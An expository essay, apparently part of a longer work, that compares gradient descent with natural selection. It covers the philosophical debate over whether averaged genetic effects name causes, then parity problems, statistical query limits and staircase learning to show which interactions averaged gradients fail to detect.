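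Throughout training, a weight stays in the same network with the same other weights, though their values change. In this respect gradient descent is closer to asexual evolution, where whole genomes compete as units, than to sexual evolution.

In an asexual population, a harmful mutation can spread because it shares a genome with a useful one. Suppose one mutation raises fitness by 0.1 and another in the same genome lowers it by 0.03. If they don't interact, together they raise fitness by 0.07, so both spread. Recombination can separate them, after which selection acts on each. Gradient descent avoids this problem without separating anything, because backpropagation gives each weight its own slope. The same step can move one weight up and another down.

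Kucharavy and colleagues argue that algorithms gain nothing by mixing successful mutations, as recombination does. They found that mutations that lowered the loss were about as close to perpendicular to each other as random mutations were, and concluded that averaging them would be counterproductive. The measurement does not support that conclusion, because in a network with thousands of weights, two mutations can share a small component along the gradient and still be almost exactly perpendicular. Averaging 100 of them would preserve the shared component and shrink the rest about tenfold. Evolution strategies rely on this kind of cancellation when they estimate a gradient from random perturbations.

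Alleles also exist in many copies. When selection raises an allele's frequency from 20 to 22 per cent, the alternatives still make up 78 per cent of the copies, and they can spread again if conditions change. A training step, by contrast, replaces a weight's old value with a new one. Unless someone has saved an earlier version of the network, only further training can bring the old value back.

Selection also depends on differences between copies. Grimmer's model starts from a single asexual individual, so selection has no effect in the first generation because there is no variation to act on. Mutation then adds the same amount of variance, μ², each generation. The mean moves by μ² times the slope in the second generation and 2μ² times the slope in the third. Gradient descent also starts from one individual, but it moves at full speed from the first step because the programmer sets the learning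 rate.

Some alleles bias their own transmission by getting into more than half of an organism's eggs or sperm. It is unclear whether a weight could do anything comparable, since training changes its value without copying it.

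## Does an averaged effect name a cause?

An allele can spread despite harming some of its carriers if it helps the others enough. Its average effect correctly describes the population but may not match its effect in any one organism. Since the 1980s, philosophers of biology have disagreed about whether such an average identifies a cause of the allele's success.

The dispute grew out of the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Dawkins popularised. According to Queller's *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords, and the causes of selection*, this view holds that an allele's success is its fitness averaged over all the environments it occurs in, and that those environments include other genes. Critics reply that this is bookkeeping, which records the results of selection without explaining them.

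### Sober and Lewontin's argument

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the critics' case in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever selection acts on, a biologist can calculate the change in an allele's frequency by averaging the fitnesses of the genotypes that contain it.
2. Because the calculation always works, its success is no evidence that selection acts on single alleles.
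3. A genuine cause of higher fitness does not raise fitness in some contexts and lower it in others.
4. Some alleles do raise fitness in some genotypes and lower it in others.
5. The average fitness of such an allele is therefore an artifact of the calculation, and selection acts on the genotypes.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the same limitation applies to the Price equation. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

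Sober and Lewontin's best-known example is sickle-cell anaemia, but their argument also applies to the two-locus example from earlier sections. Allele A lowers fitness by 0.1 in an organism without B and raises it by 0.3 in an organism with B. If half the population has B, the average effect of A is +0.1 and A spreads. On Sober and Lewontin's view, A spreads because organisms with both alleles do well, and the average effect does not explain the spread.

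The third premise has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version requires a cause to make the same contribution in every context, so an allele that added 0.1 to fitness in one background and 0.3 in another would not count as a cause. The weaker version requires only that a cause raise fitness in at least one context and lower it in none. Philosophers call this a Pareto-style requirement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto's idea that a change is a clear improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. *Sober's Use of Unanimity in the Units of Selection Problem* explains that Sober's later book, *The Nature of Selection*, uses a general account of causes in populations to address the question of what selection acts on.

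*Evaluation of evidence in group selection debates* (1986) describes a related test from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Under this test, entities of a given kind are units of selection if they have heritable, context-independent differences in fitness that do not already appear as context-independent differences at a lower level.

Additive variance is not a reliable measure of the context-independent part, because it depends on the population. In the two-locus example, if A and B occur independently and each is present in half the organisms, a third of the variance in fitness is additive. If each is present in nine-tenths of the organisms, the additive share is about 90 per cent. A still lowers the fitness of any organism without B, but such organisms are rare in the second population, so the additive share is high even though A's effect changes sign.

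### Two criteria that conflict

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later made a similar argument about groups. They objected to averaging individuals' fitnesses across groups and concluding from the average that selection acts only on individuals.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and altruists make up 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. In the first group, altruists have a fitness of 2.4 and selfish individuals 2.6. In the second, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups. But most of them live in the more successful group, so they average 2.16 across the whole population, compared with 1.64 for selfish individuals. Altruists are ahead because of the difference between the groups, which these averages don't show.

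Okasha (2004), in *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection*, finds that the two arguments, though they look alike, are incompatible if taken at face value. Anyone who accepts Sober and Lewontin's criterion for when averaging is illegitimate has to reject Sober and Wilson's.

The two criteria can conflict at a locus without any interaction. Suppose each copy of an allele adds 0.1 to fitness, so that organisms with zero, one and two copies have fitnesses of 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Sober and Lewontin would not object to averaging here, because the allele has the same effect in every genotype. But an organism can also be treated as a group of two alleles. The two alleles in a heterozygote share one body and normally have an equal chance of reaching the offspring, so neither does better than the other, and all the differences in fitness are between groups. By Sober and Wilson's criterion,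 averaging across the genotypes would hide selection at the group level.

Okasha suggests that the two arguments may be reconcilable because "genic selection" is ambiguous. It could mean competition between alleles within an organism, as when one allele gets into more than half of the sperm, or selection among organisms that favours an allele for its constant effect. The locus in the example has only the second kind, so the two arguments could both be right about it. But the averaging objection then becomes more than one objection, and whether an average misleads depends on what someone infers from it.

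### Other genes as part of the environment

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied to Sober and Lewontin in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They start from the fact that effects on fitness nearly always depend on the environment. Thick fur helps an animal in a cold winter and may harm it in a warm one, but few biologists would conclude that selection cannot favour thick fur. An allele's environment also includes the other alleles in the organism, so a biologist who accepts that selection can favour a trait whose effects vary with the weather has no obvious reason to deny that it can favour an allele whose effects vary with the rest of the genotype.

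Sterelny and Kitcher would therefore divide the population by the allele's genetic surroundings, which in the two-locus example means separating organisms with B from those without it. A raises fitness by 0.3 in every organism with B and lowers it by 0.1 in every organism without B. Within each group, A meets even the stronger version of Sober and Lewontin's requirement.

In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) objects that this division uses information about whole organisms. The figures of 0.3 and −0.1 come from comparing the fitnesses of four genotypes. Someone who knew only the average fitness of A would not know that B was the right allele to divide by, or that any division was necessary. Lloyd concludes that the genic account is derived from a higher-level account and is not an independent causal explanation.

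Lloyd's objection is convincing about how biologists obtain the figures, but the figures can still describe effects of A. Replacing the alternative allele with A in an organism that has B would raise its fitness by 0.3, regardless of how biologists obtained that number.

Sterelny and Kitcher defend alleles as causes by dividing the population and giving each allele a separate effect in each genetic background. This also removes the average that started the dispute. If 20 loci with two alleles each interacted in organisms with one copy of each gene, a single allele could have 524,288 different backgrounds. Their reply works in principle for any number of loci, but it doesn't justify replacing all those effects with one average.

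Queller gives a different reason for treating genes as causes. Selection requires a connection between fitness and what offspring inherit, so its cause should affect both. Changing a gene throughout a hare's body, including its reproductive cells, could change the hare's coat, its chance of survival and the gene it passes on. Dyeing the coat white might also help the hare survive, but its young would not inherit the dye. This argument shows that genes have a special role in selection, even if a gene's effect differs from one hare to another.

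### Causes that act differently in different contexts

Glennan (2002) rejects the third premise in *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem*, arguing that the demand for a context-independent contribution to fitness is an instance of a mistaken general principle about causes, the contextual unanimity principle. Many medicines are counterexamples to this principle. Penicillin cures many infections but can kill a patient who is allergic to it, so its effect on survival changes direction with context, yet it still causes many recoveries.

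In place of the principle, Glennan proposes to identify causes by their mechanisms, or how parts interact to produce a result. The two-locus example could have a simple mechanism. Suppose A and B each produce half of an enzyme. Making either half lowers fitness by 0.1, and having the complete enzyme raises it by 0.4. An organism with only one of the alleles has a fitness of 0.9, and an organism with both has 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2. A produces half of the enzyme in every organism, and making that half always lowers fitness by 0.1. A's net effect changes sign because the other half is sometimes missing. Biologists could not infer this mechanism from the average of +0.1 or the list of separate effects, but they could discover it without knowing how common B is.

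How common B is still affects whether A spreads. According to the philosopher Millstein's summary, Glennan holds in a later paper that processes at the level of individual organisms produce natural selection, but that many properties of populations are causally relevant to how it proceeds. The frequency of B does not itself produce an enzyme, but it is one of these causally relevant properties.

Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, also denies that causes must meet the Pareto-style requirement, and further denies that each selection process has one correct description of the forces at work and the levels at which they act. One biologist might say that selection favoured the combination AB, and another that it favoured A in organisms with B, and B in organisms with A. Both are describing the same births, deaths and enzymes, and would make the same predictions.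 On Waters's view, they have divided up the same causes differently, and there is no further fact about whose division is right.

Waters, Sterelny and Kitcher dismissed the search for the real unit of selection as "an exercise in muddled metaphysics". Lloyd answers that biologists must do much of this work before they can write an adequate genic model, because they need to know which interactions affect fitness. That seems right, but Waters can accept it, because two accounts can be equivalent once the facts are known even if one makes the facts easier to discover. The freedom to choose a description is also limited, since nobody who accepts the fitnesses in the example can say that A helps every organism that carries it.

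### The average as the result of an intervention

An average of effects can be an effect when the question is about a population. If an experimenter inserted A into 1,000 organisms that lacked it, half of which had B, their total fitness would rise by 100. The insertions would cause the whole rise, even though no organism gained the average amount.

Lee and Chow read Fisher's average effect as the result of an intervention of this kind. On their reading, calling the average an artifact is too strong, just as it would be wrong to dismiss a drug trial's average result because patients responded differently. But the average describes a specified intervention on a specified population, so a doctor who knew only the trial's average result would not know which patients the drug would harm.

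The average excess does not have this defence, because it compares existing organisms without changing any of them. Queller calls it non-causal and proposes to explain it with a causal model of fitness. If G₁ is 1 for carriers of A and 0 for other organisms, and G₂ does the same for B, the model is

W = w + s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + s₁₂G₁G₂,

plus an error term for everything else. Here w is the baseline fitness, s₁ and s₂ are the separate effects of the two alleles, and s₁₂ is the extra effect of having both. In the two-locus example, w is 1, s₁ and s₂ are both −0.1, and s₁₂ is 0.4.

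An earlier section considered a population in which A and B each had a frequency of 0.2 and half of A's carriers also had B. The average excess of A was 0.0625. The model divides it into these parts:

| Source of the difference between carriers of A and other organisms | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Separate effect of A | −0.1 |
| Separate effect of B, which 50 per cent of carriers have, against 12.5 per cent of other organisms | −0.0375 |
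| Joint effect of A and B in the half of carriers that have both | +0.2 |
| Average excess | +0.0625 |

A therefore spreads in this population only because of its joint effect with B. Sober and Lewontin are right that 0.0625 does not show this. But Queller's explanation is still about A, and it needs only one other gene. More generally, Queller argues that such an explanation has to include only the genes that are associated with the allele or interact with it non-additively.

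### A weight with mixed effects

These philosophers were writing about organisms and did not themselves extend their arguments to neural networks. In ordinary backpropagation, the contexts are the training inputs.

Suppose that raising a weight by a small amount would lower the loss by 1 unit on each of 60 inputs and raise it by 1 unit on each of the other 40. The total loss would fall by 20 units, an average of 0.2 per input. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight. It would respond in the same way to weights with quite different effects:

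| Type of weight | Effect of a small increase | Average gain per input |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Helps on 60 inputs by 1 unit each, harms 40 by 1 unit each | 0.2 |
| Specialised | Helps on 20 inputs by 1 unit each, has no effect on 80 | 0.2 |
| Uniform | Helps on all 100 inputs by 0.2 units each | 0.2 |

The specialised weight meets the Pareto-style requirement, and only the uniform weight makes the same contribution in every context. By either standard, the mixed weight is not a cause of better performance. But the gradient is correct in all three cases. If nothing else changes, a small enough increase in the mixed weight will lower the training loss by the stated amount.

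The per-example gradients would distinguish the three weights, so a programmer can divide the inputs the way Sterelny and Kitcher divide a population. Lloyd's objection is also less of a problem here, because a program can compute the effect on every input at a given step, whereas a biologist can rarely measure an allele's effect in every genotype.

Even the full set of per-example gradients describes only the effects of small changes to the current weights, not what a weight contributes to the finished network. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, training ended with w₁ at about 0.83 and w₂ at about 1.20. The slope for w₁ was then zero on every input. But setting w₁ to zero would raise the loss from 0 to 0.5, and the network could then output only zero.

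w₁ also has no fixed function that you can read from its value. Changing the signs of both weights would leave every output the same, so whether 0.83 is a good value depends on w₂. The loss depends only on the product of the weights, so we could equally well describe training as having adjusted the product. Waters has this sort of choice between descriptions in mind.

### What "selected for" can mean

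Suppose the best value of a mixed weight is 1 for 60 inputs and −1 for the other 40, and the loss on each input is half the squared distance between the weight and its best value for that input. At a weight of 0, the slope is −1 for each of the 60 inputs and +1 for each of the 40, which matches the mixed weight in the table. The average slope is −0.2, so training raises the weight until it reaches 0.2, where the average slope is zero.

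| | Loss on each of the 60 inputs | Loss on each of the 40 inputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Training selected the value 0.2 for lowering the average loss, but the same is true of any weight that gradient descent has moved to its best value, so this explains little about this particular weight. Training did not select 0.2 for improving performance on every input, because performance on 40 of them became worse.

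A more informative claim is that training made the weight positive because of its effect on the 60 inputs. Retraining without those inputs would bring the weight to −1, and retraining without the other 40 would bring it to 1. The 60 inputs therefore explain why the weight is positive, and the 40 explain why it is no higher than 0.2.

We can also add up how far each group of inputs pushed the weight during training, but the totals don't measure how important either group is. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all 100 inputs in every batch, the 60 inputs push the weight up by a total of 4.92 over the first 100 steps, and the 40 push it down by 4.72. The difference, 0.2, is the weight's net change. After 1,000 steps, the totals are 48.12 and 47.92. The weight has hardly changed in the last 900 steps, but the totals are about ten times as large because the two groups keep pushing it in opposite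 directions. The totals are exact at every step, but Sober and Lewontin's complaint about bookkeeping applies well to them.

Saying that training *kept* a weight for some effect requires further evidence. A weight may stay still because the inputs push it equally in both directions, or because it doesn't affect the loss on any of them. Moving it slightly distinguishes these cases. If someone changed the mixed weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the average slope would become +0.1 and further training would bring it back. A weight with no effect on the loss would stay at its new value unless something else in the training method moved it, such as a penalty on large weights.

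The same averaged effect can also be described in more than one way. Suppose the 60 inputs are all pictures of dogs on grass. Training might have raised the weight for detecting dogs or for detecting grass, and a list of the pictures does not settle which. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, discusses a similar problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for biology. Fodor argued that "there was selection for trait T" contains an opaque context, in which a true statement can become false when one description replaces another that applies to exactly the same things. For example, every heart that pumps blood also thumps, but selection favoured hearts for pumping. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot explain which traits organisms have, but Sober disagrees.

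Experiments can often separate two such descriptions. An animal would survive with a silent heart that pumped normally, but not with one that thumped without moving blood. Similarly, a programmer could replace the grass in the 60 pictures with sand and recompute the slopes at the steps where training raised the weight. If the slopes stayed the same, grass was not the reason, but if they vanished, the dogs alone were not enough. The weight might also have depended on both together.

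The answer depends on when the experiment is done. A weight might rise early in training because it helps with pictures of dogs, and later changes to other weights might make it useful for bears instead. Tests on the finished network would reveal the effect on bears but would not show that it had anything to do with the earlier rise. Explaining the weight's value by one of its effects would require evidence from the training history that the weight already had that effect when training moved it or held it in place, and that it would have ended up at a different value without the effect.

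In a real network, the last condition requires a decision about the other weights. Removing the 60 inputs and training again would change all the other weights, which might in turn change the weight under study. Holding the other weights to the values they had at each step of the original training would isolate the direct influence of the 60 inputs, but would create a network that ordinary training would not produce. Fisher's imaginary replacements raised the same difficulty, since their result depended on what the experimenter kept constant.

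## Which interactions can averaged credit not detect?

An allele's average effect can give selection a direction even when it misdescribes what the allele does in particular organisms. But if the effects in different backgrounds cancel exactly, selection has no direction, as in the rowing example when the pool was evenly divided between English and German speakers. Effects can also cancel in the gradients used to train a network, leaving interactions undetected, and this cancellation is sometimes much harder to escape in training than in selection.

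### Two loci that must match

Suppose organisms with one copy of each gene carry A or a at one locus and B or b at another. Their fitness is 1 + s if the alleles match (AB or ab) and 1 if they differ (Ab or aB). Let p be the frequency of A and q the frequency of B, and suppose that reproduction reshuffles the loci completely. Replacing a with A adds s to fitness in an organism with B and subtracts s in an organism with b, so the average effect of A is

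sq − s(1 − q) = s(2q − 1).

The average effect of A is zero when q is 1/2, however large s is. If p is also 1/2, the average effect of B and the additive variance are zero too. Selection then changes neither p nor q, although every organism's fitness depends on both loci. If s is 0.1, mean fitness stays at 1.05, while a population of only AB organisms would have a mean fitness of 1.1.

The balance is unstable. If chance raises A and B to 51 per cent, each has an average effect of 0.02s. Selection then makes both more common, which increases their average effects. With s at 0.1, their distance from 50 per cent doubles about every 15 generations at first, and both alleles pass 99 per cent after about 120 generations. If chance had lowered both to 49 per cent, a and b would have taken over instead.

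Selection restores the balance only if one allele is exactly as far above 50 per cent as the other is below it. Any other small departure eventually grows. In a population of 10,000, chance alone typically moves an allele's frequency by half a percentage point in one generation, so the signal soon returns.

As allele frequencies move away from 50 per cent, the average effect grows from zero more slowly when more loci interact. Suppose the two alleles at each locus have values +1 and −1, and fitness is 1 + s when the product across all the loci is +1, and 1 otherwise. The average effect of a +1 allele is then s times the product of the mean values at the other loci. If every +1 allele has a frequency of 51 per cent, the mean value at each locus is 0.02. The average effect is 0.02s with two loci, 0.0004s with three and 0.000008s with four.

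### Parity

Computer scientists use the same kind of product to test learning methods. In a parity problem, every input is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of some of the inputs. The learner isn't told which ones.

Suppose there are 50 independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is x₁x₂x₃. When x₁ is +1, the answer is x₂x₃, which is +1 half the time. When x₁ is −1, the answer is −x₂x₃, which is also +1 half the time. So x₁ alone gives no information about the answer. Neither does x₁x₂, because the answer also depends on x₃, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

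A learner can check any other guess by multiplying the guessed product by the answer. Inputs that appear in both cancel, since each squares to 1, and the product of the remaining inputs averages zero unless the guess was exactly right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner therefore cannot use correlations to find out which parts of a wrong guess were correct. There are 19,600 ways to choose three inputs from 50, and a guess with two of the three right averages zero, just like a guess with none right.

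These interactions are among inputs, not weights, so they limit the gradients of weights indirectly. If the loss is minus the correct answer times the network's output, the slope for a weight is minus the average of the correct answer times the output's sensitivity to that weight. This sensitivity depends on the inputs, so the slope measures how well the sensitivity correlates with the parity. In a network that only adds up weighted inputs, the sensitivity to the first weight is x₁, which is uncorrelated with the parity, so the average slope is exactly zero. The weights in such a network do not interact under this loss, unlike w₁ and w₂ in the earlier two-weight example.

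Individual examples contain the missing information. Averages "can miss constraints encoded in individual samples" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Two examples that differ only in x₁ have opposite answers, which shows that x₁ matters. More generally, each example gives one equation about which inputs belong to the product. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations, can solve these equations using a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

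Elimination has this advantage only when every answer is correct. Barak and colleagues write that if even a small fraction of answers are wrong, researchers believe the number of steps needed to find k relevant inputs among n grows as n to a power proportional to k.

### Why gradients barely depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on randomly chosen parities of d inputs. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than guessing.

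To explain this, they compared the gradients that different parities would produce in the same network. Only the part of the gradient that varies with the target can guide training towards it. For squared loss and a single weight, that part is minus the average of h(x)g(x) over inputs x, where h is the target and g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight.

There are 2ᵈ parities of d inputs, and no two of them correlate. They behave like perpendicular axes, and g behaves like an arrow. The squares of the arrow's components along all the axes cannot add up to more than its squared length. Its average squared component is therefore at most the mean square of g divided by 2ᵈ. Adding up all the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

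variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is an upper limit on the total mean squared sensitivity. With 30 inputs, the target typically changes the gradient by no more than about G/33,000. With 100 inputs, the figure is about G/10¹⁵. The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not avoid it.

The theorem applies to the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, at weights chosen without knowledge of the target. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. With the right algorithm, a learner could work out the parity from the gradients on individual examples.

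The statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, rules out that route. In this model, a learner may not examine individual examples. It can ask for the average of any quantity it chooses, but the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. By the same geometry, a query with values between −1 and 1 can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. If τ is 0.01, each query can test at most 10,000 of them. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ parities, so a learner might need about 10²⁶ queries.

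This argument assumes the parity is unknown. If the task is always to multiply all the inputs together, a query learner can give that rule without making any queries, but neural networks still have trouble learning it. Shoshani and Shamir explain why for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof assumes Gaussian starting weights, Gaussian noise at every step, and a loss equal to minus the average of the answer times the output. Training leaves this loss within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, where |S| is the number of inputs in the product, unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the network's width, is exponentially large in |S|.

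The constants in the proof are very conservative. For 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units, noise of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the theorem covers only products of about 1,540 inputs or more, but the networks that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained already failed on products of around 30.

The starting weights also matter. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent can efficiently learn the product of all the inputs if the weights start at +1 or −1, but not if large enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights. A threshold unit with equal weights takes a majority vote of its inputs, and with 101 inputs, the correlation between this vote and the product of all the inputs is about 0.08 in absolute value. Shoshani and Shamir prove that this correlation is usually exponentially small when the weights are random Gaussian values.

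### Evolution as learning from correlations

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) applies learning theory to natural selection. In Valiant's model, a genome encodes a rule that turns circumstances into responses, such as which proteins a cell makes when certain chemicals are present. An organism's performance is how well its responses match the ideal ones on average. Mutation produces variants of the rule, and selection favours those that perform better. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class without an enormous population or number of generations.

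In this model, the only feedback is "aggregate over life experiences" (*Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*), so selection never acts on the response to a single circumstance. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) recounts Vitaly Feldman's 2008 proof that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a rule and receives only its approximate correlation with the ideal rule.

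One direction of the proof is fairly simple, because a learner can imitate evolution by querying how well each mutant performs and keeping the ones that selection would keep. For the other direction, evolution has to imitate a learner. Roughly, Feldman constructed mutations that improve performance only if the answer to a query exceeds a threshold. The presence or absence of such a mutation in the genome then records the answer and determines which mutations come next.

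The equivalence means that parity is as hard for evolution as for a learner limited to correlations. Valiant had already observed that parities are not evolvable even when every combination of inputs is equally likely. For example, if a cell's only feedback were average performance, it could not reliably evolve to respond exactly when an odd number of chemicals were present from some unknown subset of 100 chemicals.

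The matching loci pose an easier problem, although their fitness is also a product. Their alleles are the inputs, and half of all genotypes have the higher fitness, so selection only has to bring the population to one of those genotypes. In Valiant's model, a single genome has to encode the right response to every combination of inputs. The failure on parity therefore does not show that selection cannot assemble alleles that work well together.

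### Progress before the loss falls

A product of only a few inputs is much easier to learn. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on products of two, three or four inputs among 10, 20 or 30, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With at least one of four learning rates, every main combination of network, loss and starting weights reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. For k relevant inputs among n, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries.

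Accuracy usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly. Training does not seem to have found the answer by random search, which would sometimes succeed early, because none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network received.

Barak and colleagues found that the average gradient can identify the relevant inputs from the start of training. Suppose one ReLU unit has five inputs, each +1 or −1, with all its weights at 1, and the correct answer is x₁x₂. The unit is active when most inputs are +1. The slope of the loss for the first weight depends on the correlation between the unit's activity and x₂, because x₁ appears twice and cancels. Nothing cancels for the third weight, so its slope depends on the correlation between the unit's activity and x₁x₂x₃. The slopes are −0.1875 for each relevant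 weight and +0.0625 for each of the others. A training step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three, even though a single ReLU unit cannot compute the answer.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks quickly as problems get larger. With four relevant inputs among 51, the slopes are about 0.0011 and 0.00007 in size, and distinguishing the larger one from the variation between examples takes several hundred thousand examples.

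They also analysed a simplified network in which the long plateau can be calculated. Suppose there are three groups of 100 inputs, and the answer is the product of one input from each group. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. If all the weights start at 1, only the weights on the three relevant inputs have nonzero average slopes, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. With very small steps and suitable units of time, each of these weights is 1/(1 − t) at time t.

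| Time | Each relevant weight | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.71 | 3.4 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of training, while accuracy hardly changes. Each relevant weight has to stand out against 99 irrelevant ones, and the answer is usable only if all three sums are usually right. The weights grow in the same pattern as the alleles whose fitness was a product, because the signal for each part depends on how far the others have already moved.

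*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later reduced the number of examples needed from about dᵏ⁺¹ to about dᵏ⁻¹, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant ones. It uses only the sign of each slope, so every weight moves by the same amount. With three relevant inputs among 50, the number of examples falls from 6.25 million to 2,500, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

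### Learning interactions in stages

A network can learn an interaction more easily if a simpler part of the target gives it a first step. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three relevant inputs among d:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any method that only fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A wide network with one hidden layer can learn the second function, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to d.

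For example, suppose a unit computes t + t²/2, where t = uz₁ + vz₂. Its output contains the interaction uv·z₁z₂, and the other terms of t²/2 are constant across inputs because z₁² and z₂² are always 1. Suppose also that both weights start at 0 and the loss is minus the average of the target times the output. If the target is z₁z₂ alone, the slope is −v for u and −u for v. Both slopes start at 0, so neither weight changes. If the target is z₁ + z₁z₂, the slope for u starts at −1. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, u is 0.1 and the slope for v is −0.1, so learning the z₁ term has made the z₁z₂ term detectable.

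The same can happen with matching loci. Suppose A also adds a small amount to fitness whether or not it matches. A then spreads even when both loci start at 50 per cent, and once it reaches 60 per cent, B has an average effect of 0.2s.

Abbe and colleagues' condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets it, because the first four terms introduce every input separately. But z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃ and z₄ first appear together. For a very wide network with one hidden layer that uses each example only once, the condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient apart from some special cases.

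Researchers have since extended the idea to larger steps and deeper networks. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) discusses "leap complexity", which allows a term to introduce several new inputs at once, and defines staircases that a deep network can build layer by layer. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) constructs a "deep staircase" in which a network that has learned the first features can reach the next ones only through a signal sent back between layers, so training each layer separately would miss them.

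A teacher can also supply intermediate answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to tell whether an odd number of lines in several pictures sloped downwards. With enough pictures, networks trained on the final answer alone made no progress, even after 20,000 training steps. Networks that also learned the slope of each line trained for only 2,500 steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of answers in which each later one is a product of three bits. Revealing one of the bits leaves a product of two, which a network can learn from far fewer examples.

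### Small batches and high precision

The statistical query limits assume that training uses only approximate averages. Actual training averages over a finite batch, and the average of a small batch can reveal the individual examples in it. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this matters. Let b be the batch size and ρ the spacing between the values a computer can record for a slope, with slopes kept between −1 and 1.

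If bρ is below 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can match any method that learns from individual examples, so it can learn parities. If bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of weights, stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

The first result uses averages to count examples. In a batch of 100, the share of examples with a given property is always a multiple of 1/100, so a precise enough average gives the exact number that have it. The method counts the examples that begin with a certain string of bits, and lengthens the string, with a new batch each time, until only one example matches. The averages then give that example's remaining bits.

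A batch of 100 requires a spacing finer than 1/800, which takes about 10 bits of precision, and a batch of a million takes about 23 bits. With a spacing of 0.01, the result covers batches of up to 12 examples, while the limit to statistical queries applies only to batches of many times 10,000. The theorems do not settle the range in between.

*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) still builds on the result for large batches. The result for small batches is less relevant to ordinary training, because it requires a network designed so that its gradients provide the information needed for learning. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, consider more usual networks, trained without added noise. Training these networks can still be very slow, even on one example at a time, the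 smallest possible batch.

The proposed explanation is that the loss is too flat early in training. The average gradient is tiny compared with the variation between examples, so the weights move almost at random. If the inputs have d independent Gaussian components and the target is a product of p smooth, bounded factors, each depending on a different direction in the input, training needs on the order of dᵖ⁻¹ steps when p is at least 2. With p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about a million steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the training steps are small enough and that rare extreme values do not dominate the gradients.

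Flatness can hinder training even when there are no false solutions to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that for one tree-shaped model, no spurious local minima of minimum norm prevent it from learning parity, although parity remains hard to learn.

A network can partly compensate for imprecise gradients by having more varied hidden units. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure this variety by an "effective width", which counts units with nearly identical responses only once. For a product of k inputs among D, with no negative starting weights, they find that the signal becomes detectable when

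effective width × number of examples ≈ Dᵏ⁻¹,

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. For three relevant inputs among 100, the product is about 10,000. A network with an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000 examples to detect the signal, and one with an effective width of 100 would need about 100. Once the relevant inputs are known, a network needs only about k units to compute the answer, however many irrelevant inputs there are.

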